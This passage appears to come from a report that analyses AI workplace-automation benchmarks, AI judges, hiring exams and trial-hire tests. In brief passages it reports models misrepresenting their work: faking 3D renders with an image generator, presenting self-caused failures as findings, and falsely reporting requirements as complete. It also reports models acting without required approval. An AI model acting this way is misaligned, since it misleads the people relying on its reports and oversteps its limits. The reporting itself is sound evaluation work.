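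Each project consists of a brief, any input files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. One asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a supplied voiceover. Another asks for a 3D model and pictures of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis. The freelancers reported that the work took over 6,000 hours and was worth $143,991, or about $600 a project. The median price was $200, and the median length was 11.5 hours.

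Three human judges compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

In October 2025, Manus, a commercial AI agent, did best of six systems, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Those 6 were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. Across all the systems, about 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. Some had more than one of these problems. In one case, the AI delivered 8 seconds of video for a brief that asked for 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and interactive charts.

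The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. This is little evidence of how reliably they recognize a success, because almost every deliverable failed, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues did audit every deliverable that the judges had passed. They expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

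The judges also knew which deliverable was the professional's, because they used it as the reference. A judge who expects AI work to be bad might look harder for faults, while one impressed that a machine made an animation at all might be lenient. Nobody has measured which effect is larger here.

The choice of projects matters at least as much. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team, and anything that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as the server side of a website. Brand and Burnham point out that this last rule tilts the index towards multimedia, which AI models generally handle less well than text. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval's tasks but passed only 6.3% of these projects. The standards for passing differ somewhat, but a gap this large is strong evidence of uneven ability,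 even within work that people do entirely at a computer.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a system able to do all present remote work, without special preparation for the test, would probably have general skills like a person's and, unlike a calculator, could also take on new jobs as they appeared. Nilsson's educable systems were meant to meet the same condition about preparation. To guard against such preparation, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI keep 230 of the 240 projects private. As a result, outsiders can check very little, and Epoch AI gives the verdict "Not enough info" in its benchmark catalogue entry, *Remote Labor Index*.

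### Better models and better equipment

Scores rose quickly in 2026. The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| System | Result published | Projects passed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 10 | 4.2% |
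| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's rate first appeared as 16.1%. The difference may come from which projects count, since 38 successes in all 240 projects is 15.8% and 37 in the 230 private ones is 16.1%. Either way, the margin of error is nearly 5 points in each direction. Even with that margin, Fable 5 beat the other systems, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are too close to each other to rank. AI companies have released stronger models since July, so the best current system would probably score higher.

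The models improved, but they also got more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In July, each system had up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs for 3D modelling, video editing, music and other work, plus a powerful graphics chip when the project needed one. The Center for AI Safety also used new scaffolds. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding tools, and added a way to control the screen by taking screenshots, clicking and typing.

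It also added a worker-critic loop. One AI agent does the project, and a second opens the files, compares them with the brief and lists what is wrong, as a demanding client might. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must therefore be due to better equipment, though it is hard to say how much. In the original tests, GPT-5 passed four projects with one scaffold and two with another. But the longer time limit and much of the extra software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, so those two changes alone don't explain the later results. Running an older model with the July equipment would help show how much of the rise came from the equipment.

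The three models tested in July had similar equipment but different budgets. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could spend up to $50 per project, and Fable 5 up to $150. The Center for AI Safety set the limits so that models would seldom reach them, and Fable 5 costs more per token, so it did not get three times as much computing for its $150. But the critic loop lets a system use extra money to improve its work, so some of Fable 5's lead might disappear if every model had the same budget.

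How much this matters depends on the question. To measure what AI can do today, a trial should give it the best available equipment and a generous budget. But a forecast of next year's scores based on the past trend partly extrapolates improvements in software and time limits, and raising a time limit from one hour to 24 is a one-time change.

### An AI judge that was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing it with an AI judge that could open both deliverables in the proper programs and decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center adjusted one threshold until the judge passed about as many deliverables from four earlier models as human judges had, then applied it to two newer models.

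| Model | Rate from human judges | Rate from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge passed GPT-5.5's work about three times as often as human judges did, and Opus 4.8's more than twice as often, although its ranking of the models was close to the human one. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of the model. It built a crude, malformed model and made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of using the model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, and AI systems are still poor at operating such software. An AI judge therefore tends to have the same weaknesses as the system it is judging.

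The critic loop may add to the problem, because a system that revises its work until it passes one AI's review is likely to produce work that passes another AI's review, whether or not a client would want it.

The errors AI judges make on new AI models are a serious difficulty for any test that relies on these judges to measure how close AI is to a professional standard. Calibrating the judge against people doesn't solve this, because the calibration uses old models. The errors are probably smaller in tests where the judge checks a written answer against a list of facts, which is easier than inspecting a 3D model. An AI judge may still be good enough for comparing AI models with each other.

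### Time horizons outside software

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR tests a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The horizon is h, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

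The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the AI. The Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long the professionals had taken and found that the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. A model that passes 16% of both short and long projects has no length at which it succeeds half the time, so the curve gives no useful estimate.

Current models can't transcribe a piece of music or playtest a game, which a professional can do fairly quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and programming tasks that would take a person hours. Human time is a reasonable measure of difficulty among similar tasks, because a long programming task usually contains more steps of the same kind than a short one. It is a worse measure across different kinds of work, where it mostly reflects what people find slow.

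Despite this result, length may still affect how well AI does. If most long projects are in fields where AI does well, success could fall with length within every field and still look flat overall. The professionals also estimated their own hours, and the few successes were divided among the groups. Other tests do find a strong effect of length. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* describes OSWorld 2.0, which tests long office procedures at a computer. The best systems finish almost none of the longest procedures, however many steps they are allowed.

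Even where horizons make sense, one model can have different horizons for different kinds of work. In February, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) noted that METR's horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and clicking. A model with a five-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of three to eight minutes there. Reporting only the five-hour figure would hide that weakness, so a long horizon is evidence of skill at one family of tasks, not of generality. Measurement is also becoming difficult in METR's own area. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

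### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested AI on three tasks from work at the organization, mostly his own. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI to do it well enough that he would use the result.

| Task | Result | Ho's forecast for even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model | It worked, but had wrong numbers and missing features | Late 2027 |
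| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but with many errors and poor explanations | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | Copied the main text to one site, then invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

Copying the article is mostly tedious clerical work that takes Ho about two hours. One system could not copy and paste the whole document. Ho had also given Claude about forty comments on the article over two rounds, as his colleagues would for him. The revisions fixed some problems, but new ones appeared, and he decided he would rather start again.

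Even if AI mastered all three, Ho did not expect to lose his job at once, because he would move on to parts of the work that AI could not yet do. He gives the example of podcast interviews, where if an AI wrote better questions in advance, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions. Such tasks are hard to list beforehand because people often notice them only when everything else has become easy.

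By October, Epoch AI had turned Ho's experiment into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

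In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the rubric that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. They did best at clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis. Hong and colleagues warn that the score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier items. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

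Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which a manager who read only the summary might have believed.

Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task keeps the test useful for tracking what AI can't do yet, but it also leaves a success out of the score. If Epoch AI keeps dropping tasks that AI has mastered, its scores could stay near 65% while AI takes over more of the organization's work. An estimate of how much of a job AI can do therefore has to include the retired tasks.

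In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee.

These trials get closer to a real job than GDPval does, but they cover one small employer with unusual work. Epoch AI's staff study AI for a living, so they probably know how to get good results from it, and they hold published research to a high standard. A firm that needs a rough internal memo might accept work that Epoch AI would send back. The trials also include only 11 tasks, so one unusually hard or easy task changes the average by several points.

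Ho was both the judge and the person whose work the AI was meant to match, and he always knew which work was the AI's. He judged each result by whether he would use it, which depends partly on tastes that another editor might not share. A fairer comparison would mix the AI's results with first attempts by new employees and hide who made each one. New employees often need several rounds of comments too, so some of their first attempts might also fall short of the rubric.

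### A day among simulated colleagues

In a simulated office, researchers can repeat the same workday many times and include the colleagues that freelance projects leave out. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models in 56 simulated companies. Each simulation is a nine-hour workday with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. The AI has routine duties and a project that depends on other departments, and new events keep occurring. It passes only if it does everything required and nothing forbidden.

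Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models passed less than 20%. The best result is impressive for a test with no partial credit, but a firm could hardly leave an employee unsupervised if they got something important wrong three days out of ten. Because the test has so few workdays, the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

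The test is also narrow. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) counts it as covering a single occupation and classifies its simulated colleagues as scripted. CoworkerBench itself has 100 tasks in 60 occupations, and other AI models play colleagues with their own goals and authority. The tasks are technically easy. In one, the AI plays a television programming director handling a network broadcast that displaces a local show. It must get the sales manager's written agreement before offering an advertiser a replacement slot. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything correctly in one of three runs but made the offer without approval in the other two.

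Astra was the best model overall and passed 68.2% of single runs. It passed 84.0% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 50.0% in all three. If every attempt had the same independent 68.2% chance of passing, those two figures would be about 97% and 32%. Astra must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and poor at others, which is useful to an employer who can find out which tasks it does dependably.

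Overall, the models passed 92.8% of the checks on technical matters but only 61.3% of those that required discretion and fairness, such as keeping a secret. More reasoning reduced failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%. Models that scored higher on a broad index of capability did better on most checks, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation for keeping confidences was only 0.30. If this holds up elsewhere, progress on ordinary tests may be a poor guide to whether AI can do the parts of a job that depend on trust.

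Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals do the same workdays. The average AI outperformed them on everything except discretion. This comparison is useful because readers might otherwise assume that people would pass nearly every task. The selection of tasks also makes failures more common, since the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed during development.

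An AI model graded these runs using detailed checks for each task. When Barres and colleagues removed the checks, four of the five models they tried as judges missed more than half of the failed runs. This agrees with the Center for AI Safety's finding and suggests that AI judges need precise criteria.

### When partial success saves money

A success rate of 16% could be a bargain or a waste of money, depending on what the failures cost. The calculation of time saved on GDPval also works for money. An employer who lets an AI try a task once, and has a person redo it if the result isn't acceptable, saves money only if the AI succeeds more often than this:

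break-even success rate = (A + C) / H

A is the cost of the AI's attempt, C is the cost of checking it, and H is what the person charges.

The Remote Labor Index provides rough values. Its judges took 11.4 minutes on average to check a deliverable, and that time costs about $4 at the freelancers' average rate of roughly $21 an hour. The table assumes the AI spends its entire budget.

| Price of the professional's work | AI budget | Break-even success rate |
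|---|---|---|
| $200 (median project) | $50 | 27% |
| $200 (median project) | $150 | 77% |
| $600 (average project) | $50 | 9% |
| $600 (average project) | $150 | 26% |

Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% of projects on a budget of $50 per project, and Fable 5 passed 15.8% on $150. Both rates are below break-even, even for a project of average price. Trying Fable 5 on all 240 projects would cost up to $37,000, including the checks. If its 38 successes were of average price, they would save the client about $23,000 in freelancers' fees, leaving it up to $14,000 worse off than without AI.

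The models usually spent less than their full budgets, so the true break-even rates are lower. But checking would cost a real client more than $4, because the client wouldn't have the finished professional version that the judges used for comparison. If a proper check took two hours, the break-even rate for the average project would rise from 9% to 15% with the smaller budget and from 26% to 32% with the larger one.

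A failed attempt is often still useful, though the formula treats it as worthless. Its value depends on how much of the work remains. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, an AI that costs almost nothing never quite completes it, and checking the AI's draft takes two hours. If the draft leaves 35% of the work to do, the whole task takes 5.5 hours instead of ten. If the employee has to start again, as Ho did with his article, it takes 12. The AI saves time only if its draft removes more than two hours of the employee's work.

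When work scores 65% on a rubric, the missing 35% could be a few labels on a chart or the central argument of a report. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), for example, gave AI models programming assignments in simulated companies, where they had to learn the requirements from 26 colleagues and from workplace records. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests of whether new features worked, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When Xuan gave two models all the requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments.

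An employer can't cut the cost of checking an AI's work by asking the AI whether it has finished. In Xuan's study, 31% of the requirements that models reported as complete failed their tests. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) found the same kind of false report in office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best system followed every rule in 36.2% of attempts. Some systems carried out a required check and then acted against its result.

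A client can cut costs by trying the AI only on projects that are likely to suit it. Suppose the client picked out 60 of the 240 projects as likely to suit Fable 5, and these included 30 of its 38 successes. Trying the AI on only those 60 would cost up to about $9,000 and save $18,000 in fees, so the client would gain money instead of losing it as before. Mazeika and colleagues use a measure they call "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of all 240 projects when a client uses the cheapest acceptable version of each. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if the client always knew in advance where the AI would succeed.

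Such a choice is possible only if the successes follow a pattern. A system that passes 16% of projects because it is reliable at sound editing and charts can save a client a lot of money, while one that passes a random 16% in every field may save nothing. Early savings from AI are therefore likely to come from systems that are reliable at a few kinds of work, so those savings are weak evidence of generality.

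## Interviews, hiring exams and trial employment

Employers rarely see applicants do the whole job before hiring them. They hold an interview or set a short exam, then infer how the person will work over the following years. If such inferences were also reliable for AI, an hour of questions could replace months of trials.

### Turing's test as an interview

The best-known test of machine intelligence is a kind of interview. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his examples include poetry, arithmetic and chess. But he ruled out practical demonstrations, so the game doesn't test whether a machine that claims to be a good roofer can do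 the work.

Imitating a person is different from doing a job well. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A slow, slightly wrong answer might help a machine pass as human, but it would count against someone applying for a bookkeeping job.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first experiments in which language models passed this three-party version of the game. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for up to 5 minutes, then judged which was human. A system passes if interrogators do no better than chance. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds an experiment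 with 205 people and 15-minute conversations. The table shows how often interrogators took the AI for the human.

| AI system | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without one | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
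| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | Not tested |

*Cultural Competence in Context: Large Language Model Passes the Turing Test in Finland* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in Finnish that 36 people completed.

These results show little about ability to work. The persona instructions told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They doubled GPT-4.5's score, although it could do the same jobs without them. GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write a computer program and ELIZA can only rearrange the user's words and give stock replies.

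The interrogators also asked few questions an employer would ask. They made small talk in 61% of the 5-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Ignorance was even an advantage, because interrogators were often right when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game now measures how humanlike a system seems rather than how intelligent it is.

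The outcome also depends on the judge, and the right software can often identify models that most people could not tell from a human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) had software pick out the human in 557 pairs of conversations from the 5-minute games. The original interrogators had identified the human in 55% of these pairs, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89% for the commercial AI detector GPTZero.

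Passing matters for work that consists mainly of short conversations. Jones and Bergen think current models could take over parts of such jobs without the other person noticing. But an employer would also need to know whether the model gives customers correct answers.

### An exam that Anthropic had to keep changing

Hiring exams are closer to work than Turing's game is, because applicants have to produce something. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes an exam he wrote for people applying to be performance engineers at Anthropic, who make AI software run faster on specialized chips. Applicants had four hours to speed up a slow program for a simulated chip. They could use AI tools, as they would in the job, although Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* tells applicants to complete take-home exams without Claude unless the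 company says otherwise.

About 1,000 people took the exam over a year and a half, and Hume considered it a good predictor. One applicant in an early group scored far above the rest and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers had come straight from university with little experience to show.

By May 2025, more than half of applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole exam to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then did better than almost all of them. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, started a second version of the exam there, and cut the time limit to two hours.

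That version lasted several months, until Hume tested Claude Opus 4.5. The model reached the passing score in under an hour but then stopped, having wrongly concluded, as most people do, that the speed of the chip's memory ruled out further progress. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found a way around the problem, and after two hours it matched the best human result.

The exam score is the number of clock cycles the program takes, so lower is better. The starting figure comes from documentation hosted by Mintlify, and the others come from Hume.

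| Attempt | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Starting program | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4 after many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in an ordinary session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 after 2 hours with more computing | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 after 11.5 hours with more computing | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 after many hours with an improved scaffold | 1,363 |

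Hume did not conclude that Claude could replace the engineers; they still had plenty to do, including difficult debugging, designing systems and working out how to check that those systems were correct. He found these parts of the job hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. The fastest human solution, written with no time limit, was also well ahead of Claude's best. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so that lead may have disappeared.

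Some of Hume's colleagues wanted to ban AI from the exam, while others wanted applicants to beat Claude's score by a wide margin. Hume rejected the second idea because Claude works so fast that an applicant trying to direct it might always be behind. He first tried a new problem based on a difficult piece of his own work, but Opus 4.5 solved that as well. He thought Claude had plenty of relevant training data because engineers on many platforms had struggled with similar problems.

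The third version of Hume's exam uses puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, and early scores from applicants matched the quality of their past work. But the puzzles look much less like the job. Hume wrote that the original exam "worked because it resembled real work", and that the replacement works because it simulates work that is new.

OpenAI has tested its models on coding problems like those it gives applicants for research-engineer jobs. When it published results for its o1 model in 2024, it warned that these problems take about an hour, while real research projects take months or longer. A strong score therefore did not show that the model could do the research.

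### Why short tests work for people

Psychologists measure how well a hiring method works by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. For many years, employers relied on estimates from a 1998 review. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that many of these estimates were too high.

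The dispute is about a statistical correction. Employers hire mostly people with good scores, so the workers available to study differ less from one another than the applicants did. This lowers the correlation between test scores and job performance, so researchers adjust it upwards. But in about 80% of studies, researchers tested current employees, who had almost never been hired on the basis of that test. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that these studies usually need little adjustment, although earlier reviews had made a large one.

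The last column of the table gives the chance, based on the newer estimates, that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants would also be the better worker. If scores and performance follow bell curves, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the validity.

| Hiring method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Chance the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
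| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers by fixed rules. In a work sample, applicants do a piece of the job. Both methods help predict job performance, but neither predicts it with near certainty, and their accuracy varies between workplaces. In about a tenth of settings, the validity of structured interviews (the correlation between interview scores and job performance) is probably below 0.18. Combining several methods works better than relying on one.

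A short test can predict a year's work partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who explains a difficult accounting problem clearly is more likely than average to write a good report on it. Interviews do not predict performance simply by detecting general intelligence. *Revisiting Interview–Cognitive Ability Relationships* (Berry, Sackett and Landers, 2007) found that interview ratings were less closely related to cognitive test scores than earlier reviews had suggested.

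Davis's point about exams also applies to interviews, because employers assume that applicants have memory, common sense and the ability to learn on the job. Validity figures don't measure how much a job depends on these abilities, because a correlation reflects only the effect of differences between people.

### How the inference fails for AI

An employer who hires someone after a good exam relies on several assumptions, and each can be wrong for an AI system.

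| Assumption | Why it usually holds for people | How it can fail for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects skill rather than familiarity with the questions | Few applicants have seen the questions | The training data included the questions or many similar ones |
| Someone good at the tested tasks is probably good at the rest of the job | Human abilities tend to go together | The system has a jagged profile |
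| The applicant has the basic abilities that nobody tests | Nearly every working adult has them | The system may forget earlier work or miss an obvious absurdity |
| The applicant will improve with time in the job | People learn from colleagues and from their own mistakes | The system may repeat the same mistake every week |

A numerical example shows how much the exam result can lose in value. Suppose half of the human applicants could do a job, and the exam passes 80% of those who could and 20% of those who could not. An applicant who passes then has an 80% chance of being able to do the job:

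(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Suppose the employer also thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system could do the job. Because its developer trained it on similar questions, it would pass the exam 95% of the time if it could do the job and 90% of the time if it could not. After it passes, the chance that it can do the job is still only about 51%:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.51

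The AI may well score higher than any human applicant, but the employer would learn almost nothing from its score. The same would be true of a system with uneven abilities that had never seen the questions. It could pass because it is excellent at short programming problems, and still be unable to work with colleagues for a month.

New questions help with the first problem but not the second. If a future Claude model solved Hume's puzzles, this would be good evidence that it could reason about an unfamiliar programming language, but not that it could keep track of a project or tell a manager that the plan was wrong.

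A failed test can also mislead an employer. Opus 4.5 failed a puzzle that some people could solve, but it matched the best applicant on an exam much closer to the job. An employer who saw only the puzzle result would have underestimated how useful the model was for that kind of work.

Hume's results also show that a ranking after two hours may change with more time. Opus 4.5 matched or beat everyone within the time limit, but the best person with unlimited time beat it. An employer using the two-hour exam would therefore have picked the wrong candidate for a long project.

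### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Another approach is to give the AI a goal that takes months and judge only the outcome. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. According to Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, the AI would have to research an opportunity in online retail, produce plans for a product and find a manufacturer. Suleyman told Bloomberg that Turing's original test doesn't show whether a system can plan over long periods (Fortune, 2023).

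Suleyman wanted to measure what he called artificial capable intelligence, the ability to achieve complex goals with little human help. Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* quotes a column in which he explained that the aim was to find out whether the machine "is capable of making a meaningful impact in the world", not whether it is intelligent.

The test combines several kinds of work, and the AI would have to recover from its mistakes. But a single success could easily be luck. An agent that only placed bets at fair odds could turn $100,000 into $1 million about one time in ten. If ten such agents tried, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. Three successes in three attempts would be much better evidence, because gambling would produce that result only one time in a thousand.

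Most people would also fail the test, and Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) objects that by this standard they aren't intelligent either. A system could fail despite being able to do hundreds of ordinary jobs, or pass by being brilliant at selling kitchen gadgets and nothing else. The result would also depend on competition. If thousands of people each gave a copy of the same agent $100,000, the copies would compete for the same customers, and most would probably fail even though each was as capable as one working alone.

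In 2023, Suleyman predicted that AI would create and sell products by itself within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. By January 2026 he was in charge of AI at Microsoft and called the test the next big milestone he was watching for, now with the condition that the AI make the money legally (Agarwal, 2026), so he evidently did not think any system had passed.

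### The Economic Turing Test

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a trial-hire test that covers many jobs. He discussed it in a July 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*. An employer hires an agent for a job for one to three months. If the employer decides to keep the agent and only then learns that it is a machine, the agent passes the test for that job.

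Mann would extend the test from one job to the economy by using a basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to compare prices between countries. *Economic Turing Test*, a summary of the idea, gives his threshold as 50% of "money-weighted" jobs, so better-paid work counts for more. In the formula for the measured share, the weights are shares of pay, and an occupation's pass mark is 1 if the employer would keep the AI.

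Mann calls an AI that meets the threshold "transformative" rather than AGI, because AGI has too many competing definitions. This is sensible, because an AI could meet a threshold weighted by pay without being able to do a wide range of jobs. The rule also doesn't specify whether one agent must pass for every job or a different agent could pass for each. Later versions of Nilsson's employment test have the same weakness.

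The test's great advantage is that employers would have to infer less. In a month, a bookkeeper has to remember earlier instructions, chase missing receipts and deal with the results of last week's errors. Fletcher and Khan contrast the "closed worlds" of most AI tests with open situations in which goals conflict and information is missing. A month in a real job includes many such situations without anyone having to design them.

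### What it would take to run Mann's test

Hiding which workers are AI would be difficult. A manager would become suspicious of a bookkeeper who finished a day's work in four minutes and never joined a video call. Researchers could have every worker communicate only in writing and delay the AI's replies, as Jones and Bergen did. But managers could run the messages through a detector such as GPTZero, so they would have to agree not to. At the end of the trial, the researchers should ask each manager to guess which workers were AI. If most guessed correctly, their decisions might reflect their opinions about AI as much as the quality of the work.

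Hiding that a worker is an AI also brings back a weakness of Turing's original game, because it tests how well the agent can imitate a person. The agent has to make deliberate typing errors, for example, and wait an hour before sending a finished report. One solution is to tell every manager that any worker may be an AI and to judge only the work, so that the agent doesn't need to pretend to be human.

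The test also needs human workers for comparison, because managers don't keep everyone they try out. If they would keep 80% of human recruits, requiring them to keep every AI would be unfair. Researchers would therefore have to assign people and AI agents to managers at random. Turing also used a human comparison in his game, asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine as with a person.

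Researchers would need many placements to compare people and AI agents through trial employment. Suppose managers would keep 80% of people and 60% of AI agents in some occupation. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 people and 80 AI agents. Testing 50 occupations would require about 8,000 placements. If the human workers earned $5,000 a month, their pay for a one-month test would total $20 million, not counting spending on the AI or the managers' time.

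A cheaper version could place one AI agent in each of 100 occupations with similar total pay. This would estimate the overall share to within about 10 percentage points, enough to tell 30% from 50%. But it could not show which occupations the AI can do, because a single manager might be unusually strict or generous. Measuring generality would require the more expensive version.

Whether a manager keeps an agent also depends on its price. A manager might keep a mediocre bookkeeper for $100 a month but not for $5,000. Researchers should charge managers the same for people and AI if they want to compare the quality of the work, or charge what the agent costs to run if they want to find out whether replacement would be profitable. They should also record how long managers spend checking and correcting each worker, since an agent could pass only because its manager was doing part of the job.

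Even a large trial could miss rare disasters. If none of 80 agents made a ruinous mistake in a month, the true rate could still be almost 4% a month, at 95% confidence. At that rate, more than a third of agents would make one within a year. Copies of one model may also share a hidden flaw, which makes them riskier to hire in large numbers than people whose weaknesses differ.

Existing trials have only some of these features. Epoch AI used real work from a real employer, but gave each model a single attempt at each of 11 tasks instead of a month in the job. CoworkerBench compared AI with professionals, but only on simulated workdays. Hume's exam had about 1,000 human applicants for comparison, but lasted at most four hours.

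In a much longer experiment in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, setting prices, ordering stock and dealing with customers. The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the model for the job. The customers knew they were dealing with an AI, no person ran a similar shop for comparison, and the model is now several generations old.

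## What labour markets show about substitution

Labour-market data show how thousands of clients and employers have already spent their money, while a trial hire shows only what one manager would do with an AI worker. The effects of substitution appear fastest on freelance platforms, because a client who no longer needs a writer can stop posting writing jobs.

### Fewer contracts for exposed freelancers

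In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. All of them had started at least one contract in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Siddiq and Zhang scored each freelancer's exposure to language models using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings for a model without extra software.

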